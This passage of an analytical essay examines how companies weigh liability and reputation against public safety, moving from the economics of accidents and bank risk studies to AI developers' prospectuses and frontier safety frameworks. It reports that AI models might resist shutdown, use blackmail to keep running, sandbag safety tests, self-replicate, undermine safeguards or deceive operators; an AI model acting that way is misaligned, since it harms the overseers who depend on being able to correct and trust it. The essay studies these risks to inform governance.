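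This is an example of overspending more than of crowding out. Failing computers would have hurt customers, so fear for the company's reputation directed money at a real danger. Other dangers lost funding only if they would otherwise have received that money. The comparison with places that did little is also unreliable, since they may have relied less on old software or benefited from repairs that suppliers made for everyone.

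The Y2K case therefore partly supports the main objection to Power, that fear of lawsuits and lost reputation gives firms a reason to prevent harm. Rothstein accepts a similar point about regulators. *Culture follows structure*, by HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England's health service, credits formal safety management with "transformative reductions in harm" in aviation, nuclear power and rail. Regulators in those industries made such systems compulsory. HSSIB does not test whether the systems caused the reductions, and better technology must also have made aircraft and trains safer.

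Protecting a reputation can also get in the way of safety work. In an opinion piece for the *Spectator*, Burch discusses a *Sunday Times* report that NHS England had suppressed damaging findings from clinical audits it paid for. He says it also barred the auditors from making recommendations to the hospitals where they found problems. If that is right, the rule kept advice from the hospitals, so patients could lose out even if staff had enough time for safety work. This is a newspaper allegation, and NHS England may have had other reasons for the rule.

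### The judgment-proof problem

Whether fear of liability pushes a company towards safety depends on how closely its own losses track the harm it causes. Shavell (1986) analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* for parties whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Lawyers call these parties "judgment proof" because they can't pay the full sum a court orders.

In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

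cost of care + chance of an accident × size of the harm

A company that must pay for all the harm it causes serves the public interest by minimizing its own costs. A judgment-proof company can lose no more than its assets, so it ignores any harm beyond their value. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

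How much care an injurer takes also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, an injurer pays whenever it causes harm. Shavell shows that it then takes less care the smaller its assets are, and none at all if they are small enough. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. This gives a stronger incentive to take care, because taking enough removes the liability instead of only making it less likely.

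The risk of Larkfield's $200 billion accident costs the public an expected $20 million a year but the company only $200,000. A safeguard that halved the chance of the accident would save the public $10 million a year. It would save the company $100,000 under strict liability, or the full $200,000 under a negligence rule if courts would treat the safeguard as enough care. If the safeguard costs $150,000 a year, Larkfield will buy it only under the negligence rule. If it costs $5 million a year, Larkfield won't buy it under either rule, although the public would gain twice what it costs.

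Insurance doesn't reliably close the gap. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the whole $100,000, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear, so he may reasonably decline. A law could force him to buy it, but Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to improve safety only when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. Otherwise it weakens the incentive to be careful, because customers' own assets are no longer at stake. Insurers would find it easier to check whether Larkfield has installed a monitoring system than whether anybody reads its alerts.

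The theory can also predict too much care. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* starts from earlier work showing that judgment-proof injurers can sometimes overspend on precautions. One reason is that victims can no longer claim the money spent. But the paper argues that this can't happen when a precaution reduces only the size of the harm and not the chance of an accident. If $50 billion in damage would already bankrupt a company, it gains nothing by reducing the damage from $200 billion to $50 billion.

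### Delayed, untraceable and shared harm

A company that can afford to pay for the harm it causes may also escape paying because no one sues it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists this possibility separately from the chance that injurers can't pay in full. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, object that other researchers had used the terms for these two problems interchangeably. The distinction matters for large companies because even a solvent company's expected payment is only $3 million if there is a 30% chance that anyone will trace $10 million of harm to its source.

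Delay further reduces the payment's present value. A company that discounts future losses at 7% a year values a $100 million claim twenty years away at about $26 million today. Managers who expect to leave before the claim is due may not count it at all, and the company may no longer exist by then.

Harm with several possible causes creates another gap. Suppose one company probably contributed to an injury, but the chance that it was the main cause is only 30%. If the victim must show that the company more likely than not caused the injury, the company pays nothing. Shavell (1983) concludes in *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* that making each party pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm would lead to ideal behaviour. A court would still have to estimate that probability.

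Companies have less reason to fear losing customers when their whole industry causes the same harm. If every company's product fails in the same way, customers have no safer rival to switch to, and each manager can say that the company followed normal practice. The industry may still face harsh new laws, which are a secondary risk for every company. But a company that spends more on safety to avoid those laws pays the whole cost itself, while its competitors share the benefit.

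### A catastrophe and a chatbot error

These arguments come from the economics of accidents, and applying them to AI is an inference, not a finding about how AI companies behave. A severe loss of control at Larkfield can be compared with a chatbot error in which a user follows wrong advice about a medicine and falls ill.

| Condition | Severe loss of control | Chatbot error |
|---|---|---|
| Harm exceeds the company's assets | Possibly by a factor of 100 | A $500,000 claim against a $2 billion company |
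| Harm appears late | A model could behave well for months before anyone notices the damage | The user falls ill within days |
| Harm is hard to attribute | Several developers' models and their customers' software may be involved | Larkfield has a record of the conversation |
| The whole industry shares the harm | Rivals may use similar training methods and safeguards | Rivals' chatbots gave the right advice |

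Larkfield would soon have to pay for the chatbot error in full, and it could lose customers to its rivals. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to want the error fixed, unless a disclaimer would protect the company just as well. They have no comparably strong reason of this kind to want the catastrophe prevented. If the four engineers have time for only one problem, secondary risk pushes them towards the chatbot.

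A catastrophe need not meet all four conditions. If a model caused sudden harm that investigators traced to Larkfield within a day, only the limit on Larkfield's assets would matter. Some small harms meet several conditions. If a hiring tool wrongly rejected a few hundred applicants who never learned why, Larkfield could easily compensate them, but none would sue.

### Banks with strong and weak risk functions

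Banks provide the best figures on whether formal risk management reduces large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They built an index from six features of each bank: whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, how much financial experience the board's risk committee had, and how often the committee met.

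Their main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year. From 1995 to 2010, a bank one standard deviation higher on the index had tail risk between 5.4% and 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical model. That would reduce the average fall from 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis had 10.64% lower tail risk during 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans.

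Cautious banks may choose both safer business and stronger risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out with several methods, but they consider the two explanations very hard to separate. They also found that banks with high tail risk in 1998, when Russia's financial crisis caused heavy losses, had weaker risk functions in later years. Those banks did not strengthen their risk functions more than other banks, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change.

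Balasubramanyan and colleagues used a better test of cause and effect. The Dodd-Frank Act required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. The researchers followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and compared those the law forced to change with those that already complied. They then compared banks on either side of each threshold.

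Neither the committee nor the officer had a clear effect on risk, though the first comparison gave weak evidence that appointing an officer increased risk. Risk fell substantially after the law passed, but the requirements for committees and officers don't explain the fall.

The two studies are compatible because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how senior, well paid and active the people in charge of risk were, while the later study measured whether a bank had such people at all. A bank that appoints someone to manage risk only because the law requires it can give that person a title but little power. This would be a pure form of secondary risk management, and Ellul and Yerramilli name it as the main alternative to their own hypothesis. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite Hines and Peters, who concluded that the risk committees financial institutions set up voluntarily were largely symbolic.

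A third study suggests that a risk officer can make other people less careful. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Dobbin, Kim Pernell and another colleague (2017) investigate why banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives rose sharply after many of them appointed chief risk officers. According to a University of Toronto account, they examined the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that those with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivative, but no more likely to use the safer, traditional kinds.

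The researchers offer two explanations. Risk officers had come to see their job as earning the highest return for a given level of risk, and derivatives suited that aim. Other managers may have relaxed their checks because somebody senior now seemed to be handling risk. Only the second is a form of crowding out, and the derivatives figures can't distinguish it from the first. Pernell points out that many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but got into much less trouble.

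None of this research measures harm to the public. Tail risk, for example, refers to losses for the bank's shareholders. If a government rescues a bank, the fall in its share price may not fully reflect the cost to taxpayers.

### Safety rules on Norwegian passenger ships

The closest thing to a test of displaced attention comes from shipping. The International Safety Management Code requires shipowners to run their own safety management systems, and Norway began applying it to passenger vessels in 1995. *One size fits all?* (2016) examines the 2,704 personal injuries and 938 ship accidents, such as groundings, fires and collisions with quays, that passenger ships in Norwegian waters reported between 2000 and 2014. Injuries became much less frequent over the period, while ship accidents became more frequent.

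The researchers interviewed 47 people, including regulators, company managers and crew members. They concluded that the code worked best against personal injuries, where crews had time to follow the procedures and the procedures fitted their idea of good seamanship. But too many procedures interfered with critical tasks such as navigation. Only 15 of the injuries happened on the bridge while the ship was under way, so a company could cut its injury figures sharply without making navigation safer.

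The regulators' methods may have added to the problem. Auditors had to check that a company had a safety system and followed it, but not whether the system was any good. Earlier research on the code, reviewed in *One size fits all?*, found companies doing the minimum needed to pass. It also attributed complicated procedures partly to liability law.

Paperwork is only one possible cause. Norwegian counties choose the cheapest bidder when other things are equal, and most of them fine operators whose boats run late, which could encourage smaller crews and haste. Automation and changes in reporting may also have affected the figures. The interviewers did not ask people to compare the two types of accident, so the researchers made that link themselves. Groundings and crushed fingers are both primary harms, so the study is better evidence that one kind of safety work can crowd out another than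 that fear of blame crowds out safety.

None of these studies recorded how staff divided their hours between protecting the organization and protecting other people, as a direct test would need to. In 2018 the US Congress raised the threshold at which banks must have a risk committee from $10 billion to $50 billion. Researchers could log the work of risk staff at banks that no longer had to have a committee and see whether the hours saved went to examining loans.

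## How companies describe AI risks to investors

Outsiders can rarely see how a company's staff divide their time, but they can read what a listed company tells its shareholders. Publicly traded US companies file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies going public file a registration statement, Form S-1, which contains a prospectus. Both forms list risk factors. Because these describe risks to the investment, the prominence of lawsuits and lost reputation proves little. The lists are more useful for checking whether companies mention the worst harms to the public at all.

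### Counting AI risks in annual reports

The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) summarizes a study by that business research organization and the data firm ESGAUGE of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In annual reports filed by 15 August 2025, 72% of the companies disclosed at least one material AI risk, meaning one that could matter to investors, up from 12% in 2023.

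| Type of AI risk | Companies citing it in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 38% | Disappointing AI projects (45 companies), errors in tools that customers use (42), mishandled private data (24) |
| Cybersecurity | 20% | Attackers strengthened by AI (40), weak points at suppliers (18), data breaches (17) |
| Law and regulation | About 12% | Changing rules (41), enforcement (12), unsettled legal questions (6) |
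| Intellectual property | About 5% | Copyright disputes and stolen trade secrets (24) |
| Loss of control | No category | Liability for harm by autonomous systems is among the six companies' legal questions |

The percentages for law and intellectual property are the number of companies divided by 500, and the percentage for law assumes that no company appears twice.

Reputation ranks first partly because the category is so broad. Almost any event can damage a company's reputation, so a data breach could count as both a reputational and a cybersecurity risk. Privacy appears in three categories: 24 companies described it as a reputational risk, 17 wrote about breaches under cybersecurity, and 13 treated privacy as a separate risk. Sorting every entry by cause would change the ranking.

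Companies also describe harm to other people as a risk to their own reputation. They warn that bias and misinformation could quickly erode trust (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). If a bank's lending tool is biased, the applicants it wrongly refuses are harmed first, but the risk factor covers the loss of trust among customers and investors who hear about it later.

The risk in the study closest to loss of control is liability for harm caused by autonomous AI systems. The study groups this with copyright claims over training data, and the group contains six companies, so at most six raised liability for autonomous systems. They treated it only as a legal question of who pays after harm has occurred.

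The lack of a category for loss of control is weak evidence that companies avoid the subject. Most S&P 500 companies buy their AI from other firms. An insurer may lose customers if its chatbot gives wrong answers, but it has no powerful model of its own to lose control of. A few companies, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, do build advanced models, but if only two or three reports discussed loss of control, that would be too few to justify a separate category.

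The Autonomy Institute, a British think tank, used language models to extract AI risks from S&P 500 filings for its report *Their capital at risk* (2025). It found that 380 companies had added or expanded a passage on AI risk within a year, and 193 had done so on malicious actors. The report has headings for deepfakes, energy, export controls and jobs but, like the first count, none for loss of control.

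Its 193 companies are nearly twice the 100 or so that cited cybersecurity in the other study. But the institute counted changes in wording rather than the presence of a risk, and malicious actors can do harm without breaking into computers, so small differences between types are not very informative. The share of companies that mention AI at all also depends on the date and method. *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), an update released through PR Newswire, raised the figure for 2025 to 83%. Companies that filed after the August cut-off may account for some of the increase. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) finds a similar jump after 2023 among 350 large European companies.

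### Why companies began to mention AI

Some of the growth in disclosures came from companies using more AI. Over two years, the number of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI risks rose from 14 to 63 in finance and from 5 to 47 in health care. The Conference Board points out that both industries handle sensitive data and face close regulation.

Companies also had defensive reasons to mention AI risk. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies of all sizes, and finds that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Over those years the SEC repeatedly warned companies to describe AI risks accurately, and companies faced enforcement and lawsuits over misleading claims about AI. Kaitlin Betancourt, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, gave another reason in the firm's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed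 in 2025 SEC Filings* (2025): "Companies risk being the outlier if not mentioning AI in filings". Similarly, a risk manager who copies competitors' registers can argue that everybody else made the same choice.

National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive" but still considers a company's choice of risks revealing.

The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act protects companies from certain fraud claims over forecasts that turn out wrong, as long as they gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. In its newsletter, the law firm Pomerantz (2026) stresses that these warnings must be specific rather than boilerplate. It cites 11 S&P 500 companies that mentioned reputational risk from AI without saying what might cause it. Pomerantz sues companies on behalf of investors, so it has an interest in courts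 rejecting vague warnings.

Yet *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* describes many of the disclosures as generic or short of detail on mitigation. A company with good lawyers that was concerned only with legal defence ought to be more precise. Companies may write vaguely more to avoid standing out than to win a lawsuit, or they may not yet know what their AI might do to them. Only 2.7% of S&P 500 directors had disclosed AI expertise in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021.

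### Anthropic's 93 pages

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publicly filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* puts the risk section at more than 70,000 words.

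Most of the risks in Anthropic's S-1 would be familiar to technology investors. The company might fail to keep key staff, secure enough computing power or hold on to its few largest customers. It depends on chips made in Taiwan, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company's long-term spending commitments could strain its finances if growth slows.

Other passages cover the subjects missing from the S&P 500 counts. Anthropic discusses the concern that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse such systems or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes warnings that models could "resist shutdown" and resort to blackmail to stay running. Anthropic also writes that the consequences of misaligned behaviour could grow more severe as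 models gain autonomy. IBTimes UK reports that the company presents the blackmail as something future systems might do, not as Claude's current behaviour.

Some of the warnings draw on actual events. Anthropic describes how in September 2025 it detected a hacking group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding tool against roughly 30 targets. It also cites recent cybersecurity incidents to illustrate how autonomous AI can produce unintended results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). These passages are much more specific than a sentence about "reputational harm from AI".

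Newspapers quoted the most alarming lines. Their coverage shows that Anthropic wrote about misalignment and loss of control, but it is a poor guide to how much of the 93 pages is about them.

### Where the sentences end

Anthropic writes that its models might develop faster than it can put adequate safeguards in place, which could raise the likelihood of "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" and damage its business.

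The passage starts with a primary risk, a powerful model without enough protection. It refers to the people who might get hurt only through the phrase "safety incidents", which could cover anything from a deleted file to mass deaths. It then lists these incidents beside regulation and reputation, as though all three were the same kind of trouble, and ends by presenting the loss as Anthropic's.

A second passage goes further, warning that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", along with public backlash and sweeping regulation. Anthropic could therefore suffer from the reaction to harm caused by a rival's model, even if it had done nothing wrong itself.

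In this case, an entire industry faces blame for one company's accident, which gives Anthropic a selfish reason to want its competitors to be careful. Managing this secondary risk therefore also serves public safety. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, published before the filing, an Anthropic spokesperson said the world would benefit if developers had a lawful, verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models together. Supporting a joint slowdown is easier than slowing down alone, though. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will pace its progress only if the whole industry does.

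Anthropic warns of secondary risks from manipulation that could arise even if no one is harmed. If people perceive its models as manipulative, the company could face litigation, regulatory scrutiny and reputational damage. It also focuses on secondary risk when it discusses the possibility that its models are sentient. If they were, the primary harm would be to the models, but the risk factor concerns regulation and public pressure that could restrict the company's operations.

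All of these are examples of risk translation. Investors need the translated version because they have good reason to ask how a safety incident would affect the share price. But readers are mistaken if they read the prospectus as a list of what the company considers dangerous.

### SpaceX's shorter list

SpaceX acquired Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026 and filed for its own share sale that spring. The risk factors in its filing took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15%, compared with 28% at Anthropic. Space travel and satellites account for much of SpaceX's business, so it had less reason to write at length about AI. Page counts also depend on how lawyers group and repeat their warnings.

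Reporters picked out more familiar AI risks. xAI's chatbot Grok has modes called "Spicy" and "Unhinged" with fewer safety filters. According to Gizmodo, SpaceX warned that Grok's ability to produce "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" could damage the company's reputation and cause a backlash from users or advertisers. Such images harm the people shown in them, but the loss described in the risk factor is again the company's.

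By December, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for potential litigation losses, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Some of those losses could come from complaints about sexualized images. US accounting rules require a company to reserve money for a legal loss that is probable and can be reasonably estimated. A harm with identifiable victims and lawsuits can therefore become a figure in the accounts, while a catastrophe whose losses nobody can estimate appears only in the written risk factors. If investors skim the warnings and study the accounts, they will give more attention to the measurable risk, even though the company has disclosed both.

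Anthropic concedes that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Reports expect the market to value Anthropic at over $1 trillion, but its shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. This is the judgment-proof problem from the shareholder's side. The difference between a $1 trillion disaster and a $50 trillion one therefore matters little in a document written for them.

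### Mowshowitz's complaint and the lawyers' answer

Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and was disappointed. He writes that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and treats alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, mostly as a mundane matter. He thinks the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and that it played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

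The passage, as IBTimes UK reports it, supports his point about the grammar. Anthropic writes that concerns about catastrophic or existential risk "have been raised", both inside the organization and by researchers, regulators and others. Investors learn that some people at Anthropic are worried, but not whether the company agrees or how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Some of its staff had been blunter in public. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes one employee who put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. City AM reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that developers believed their technology "could cause human extinction".

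A company has reasons not to adopt one employee's estimate in a prospectus. If its directors can't support the number, publishing it could lead investors to overestimate or underestimate the risk. But Anthropic could have stated how seriously its leadership takes the danger without giving a number.

The securities lawyer's answer to Mowshowitz is that he is looking for a safety report in a document written for investors. The SEC's Regulation S-K requires a company to explain how each risk affects the company or the securities it is selling. Writing only "this could kill many people" would not meet that requirement. Companies going public also commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies share offerings, told CBS News.

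Anthropic's lawyers also had to think about later lawsuits. Wang (2026), reporting for Reuters on SpaceX, explains that risk factors inform investors and protect companies from legal liability. The statute that protects forecasts in annual reports does not cover initial public offerings, but courts apply a similar principle to clear warnings in a prospectus. Someone who bought shares after reading that AI might escape control would struggle to claim that Anthropic had hidden the danger.

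The disclosure rule explains why Anthropic's sentences end with its own losses, but not how much the company wrote about each danger before mentioning those losses, or the tone it chose. SpaceX followed the same rule and produced a very different document. Anthropic included opposition to data centres and the possible sentience of its models, so it could also have written more about extinction without breaking any rule.

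One could test Mowshowitz's complaint about proportion by comparing the number of words given to each risk with, say, the number on chip supply. His complaint about motive is harder to test, because a mild passage might come from executives who want to reassure investors or from lawyers who remove any claim they can't document.

Investors' losses in the worst case don't support either side of this argument. Mowshowitz himself jokes that Anthropic's bonds and shares would perform identically if the company killed everyone. The risk of extinction therefore gives an investor no reason to prefer one to the other.

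### Listing a danger without ranking it

Anthropic published vague and frightening risks, including catastrophe, under its own name, although its lawyers could have removed them. Defensiveness therefore does not always keep such risks out of company disclosures.

Loss of control is easier to include in a prospectus than in a risk register, because prospectus risk factors need no likelihood score, owner or promised response. The risk manager at Larkfield who kept it off her register faced an expected penalty of only 0.02 for leaving it out, against a penalty of 1 for listing a risk she couldn't mitigate. For a prospectus, her company's lawyers want long lists, and investors can sue over a serious risk it left out. If these pressures cut the penalty for listing to 0.01, she would include loss of control without being any more worried about it.

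Anthropic had further reasons to include the extinction risk. Its employees had publicly warned about extinction a few weeks earlier, so it could hardly have claimed that the danger was unknown. Describing the risk also helps the company sell itself on safety. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote that they had started the company in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers.

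The 93 pages reveal little about how Anthropic ranks these dangers when it makes decisions. For example, Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, could carry flaws from one model into the next and advance faster than the company can evaluate and safeguard new models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also treats recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan and claims it will lose to its rivals without it. The prospectus presents both going ahead and failing to as threats to the business, which does not show what Anthropic would do if its safety staff asked for a three-month delay. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, pointed out a similar tension to CBS News, saying that Anthropic wants investors' money to build more autonomous models, yet admits that its safety work might not keep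 up with them.

Anthropic might spend far more on alignment than the brief, passive sentence in its filing suggests, or it might have written the warning and changed nothing.

Once its shares trade publicly, Anthropic will have to file annual reports with updated risk factors. Researchers could then compare the wording from year to year and see whether warnings about misalignment become more specific after an incident, get shorter after a year without one, or stay the same while the models change.

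## Misalignment and loss of control in AI developers' safety frameworks

A company can mention loss of control in a prospectus without having a plan for it, but in a frontier safety framework it has to commit to one. The framework is therefore the nearest public equivalent to a risk register.

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, proposed policies of this kind in 2023. Its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists twelve developers that have published one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all since revised or added to theirs. OpenAI now has two documents, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). The latest versions from the other four are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and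 xAI's framework of 30 June 2026.

| Developer | Place of misalignment or loss of control | How the developer judges it | What a finding leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly research areas in the 2025 framework, a full category in the 2026 one | Capability tests and three risk tiers | Safeguards before release or, for the most dangerous models, during development |
| Anthropic | A rated risk in its Risk Reports | A written argument that ends in a rating such as "low" | Publication and, in some cases, outside review |
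| Google DeepMind | One domain, shared with the automation of AI research | Capability levels | Internal approval before release |
| Meta | One of three areas of catastrophic risk | Evaluation against specific catastrophic outcomes | A decision on release and a published report |
| xAI | One of several named domains | In 2025, a benchmark of dishonesty | In 2025, a limit for release |

All five frameworks cover misalignment and loss of control in some form, so the simplest suspicion about risk registers, that they never list vague catastrophic risks, is wrong for these documents. The companies differ much more in what they have to do once they have listed the risk.

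### Entries without a limit

Google DeepMind builds its framework around "critical capability levels", levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm if nobody added safeguards. For most risks, the company uses these levels to help decide whether the risk is acceptable. For misalignment, however, the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* attached no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Staff would watch for the point at which a model could reason about deceiving its operators well enough to undermine their control, but DeepMind described the levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only".

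DeepMind, whose omission of misalignment assessors was scored at 10%, had also called the risk exploratory. It used the word to list the risk without deciding how much of it would be too much. That is better than leaving misalignment out, because somebody keeps looking at it, but it also suits a company that wants credit for listing a risk without any trouble from it. An auditor could not have checked whether DeepMind had exceeded its limit for misalignment, because it had not set one.

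DeepMind had a firmer basis for assessing misalignment where it overlaps with the automation of AI research. The 2025 version of its framework added protocols for models that could speed up AI research to a destabilizing degree, partly because such models might act without direction while working inside the company (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version merged the two domains, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The merger makes sense, since a misaligned model could do lasting damage while helping to build its successors. But staff can measure the speed of research far more easily than a model's intentions, and they may come to assess the whole domain by speed alone.

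Frontier Risk thinks the 2026 version is an improvement overall, but calls its governance section thin and objects that DeepMind still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary for users, describes two consequences of a serious finding. Managers must approve the broad release of a model with critical capabilities, and DeepMind makes a qualified promise to tell governments about an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. DeepMind also expects automated monitoring to become insufficient if models get much better at this kind of reasoning.

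Meta addressed loss of control later, in what it describes as a new section in version 2 of its framework, alongside chemical and biological weapons and cybersecurity. The framework names specific catastrophic outcomes in each area. This approach suits loss of control fairly well, because people can agree on what a disaster would look like before they agree on which ability would cause it. Meta also publishes Safety & Preparedness Reports, such as the one on its Muse Spark model, so outsiders can compare the policy with what the company did for a particular release.

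### OpenAI's test of measurability

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains the clearest entry test. It deals only with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category", with regular tests and required safeguards, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: somebody can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
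- Measurable: OpenAI can construct or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible scenario reaches the threshold of severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could have brought about the outcome with the tools available in, for example, 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

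Biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI put five other areas into "research categories", four of which concern loss of control of a model. "Long-range autonomy" means carrying out a long and dangerous sequence of actions without human direction. "Sandbagging" means performing differently in a safety test than in real use. The other two are replicating and acquiring resources while resisting shutdown, and undermining safeguards, for example by planting flaws in the safeguards' code.

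OpenAI says an area might belong on its research list either because it needs more work before anyone can measure it rigorously, or because it does no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against a tracked risk. Measurability is therefore only part of the reason loss of control was kept off the main list of tracked risks. OpenAI also wrote that its threat models for autonomy and replication, which describe how the harm would come about, were not mature enough.

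Outsiders can compare two versions of OpenAI's list of tracked risks and read the reasons for the changes, which they can seldom do with a company's risk register. The previous version had a single category for model autonomy. OpenAI split it, kept self-improvement on the tracked list and moved the rest to research. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to research, partly because it can't fully study them without classified information, a reason unrelated to how severe the harm would be. But OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not meet the definition of severe harm, so difficulty of measurement doesn't explain every change.

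Tracked categories have two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards should be. The research categories have only "potential responses", such as making self-replication a tracked category.

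Misalignment matters in OpenAI's framework mostly when it could cause a harm the company already tracks. A model rated High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. High ratings in biology and self-improvement don't carry this requirement, although a model with long-range autonomy could trigger a report on misalignment in any of the three areas. OpenAI can then argue that the model can't act alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that monitoring would catch misaligned behaviour, or that it has no access to anything it could use to do harm.

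Fortune (2025) reported that some people praised the clearer categories in OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework and its attention to replication and the evasion of safeguards, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were worried. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, argues that the new text is much better than the previous version, which had one sentence on alignment, but that its proposed safeguards against misalignment are inadequate.

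### Is the test reasonable?

The case for it is strong. A threshold works only if somebody can tell when a model has crossed it, and a company that claims to track something it can't measure may give people false reassurance. OpenAI also undertakes to develop threat models and tests for each area on the research list, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible.

The measured risks did lead to action. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company decided on 7 August that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It then required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools, and kept many Astra projects on hold until they met stricter security rules. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the first of its kind. Sabotage, which was only on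 the research list, could not have triggered the same decisions.

This approach is weak because OpenAI builds the tests and also benefits if they don't exist. If a safety team never gets the budget for a good test of sabotage, sabotage stays on the research list without any manager having to reject it. Larkfield's managers could likewise keep a risk off the register without rejecting it if every entry needed a financial estimate.

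A risk must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria. One that fails the measurability criterion goes on the research list, whether it might kill ten thousand people or ten million. OpenAI could instead have ranked risks by severity and noted how uncertain each estimate was, which would have put more risks near the top and made the list harder to act on.

Tests for help with biological weapons measure what a model can do, but misalignment depends on what a model tends to do when it could act otherwise, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI's definitions of sandbagging and undermining safeguards accordingly cover both "ability and propensity". An entry test based on capability evaluations will favour misuse over misalignment, even if the people who wrote it worry equally about both.

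The promise to halt also has a loophole, because it lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that OpenAI itself considers adequate. Some Astra training continued in August under the new security rules while other work stopped. That distinction may have been sensible, but outsiders have to rely on the company's judgment. In 2025, OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but two weeks before it confirmed Astra's rating, it was still describing the update as future work.

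### A second list for regulators

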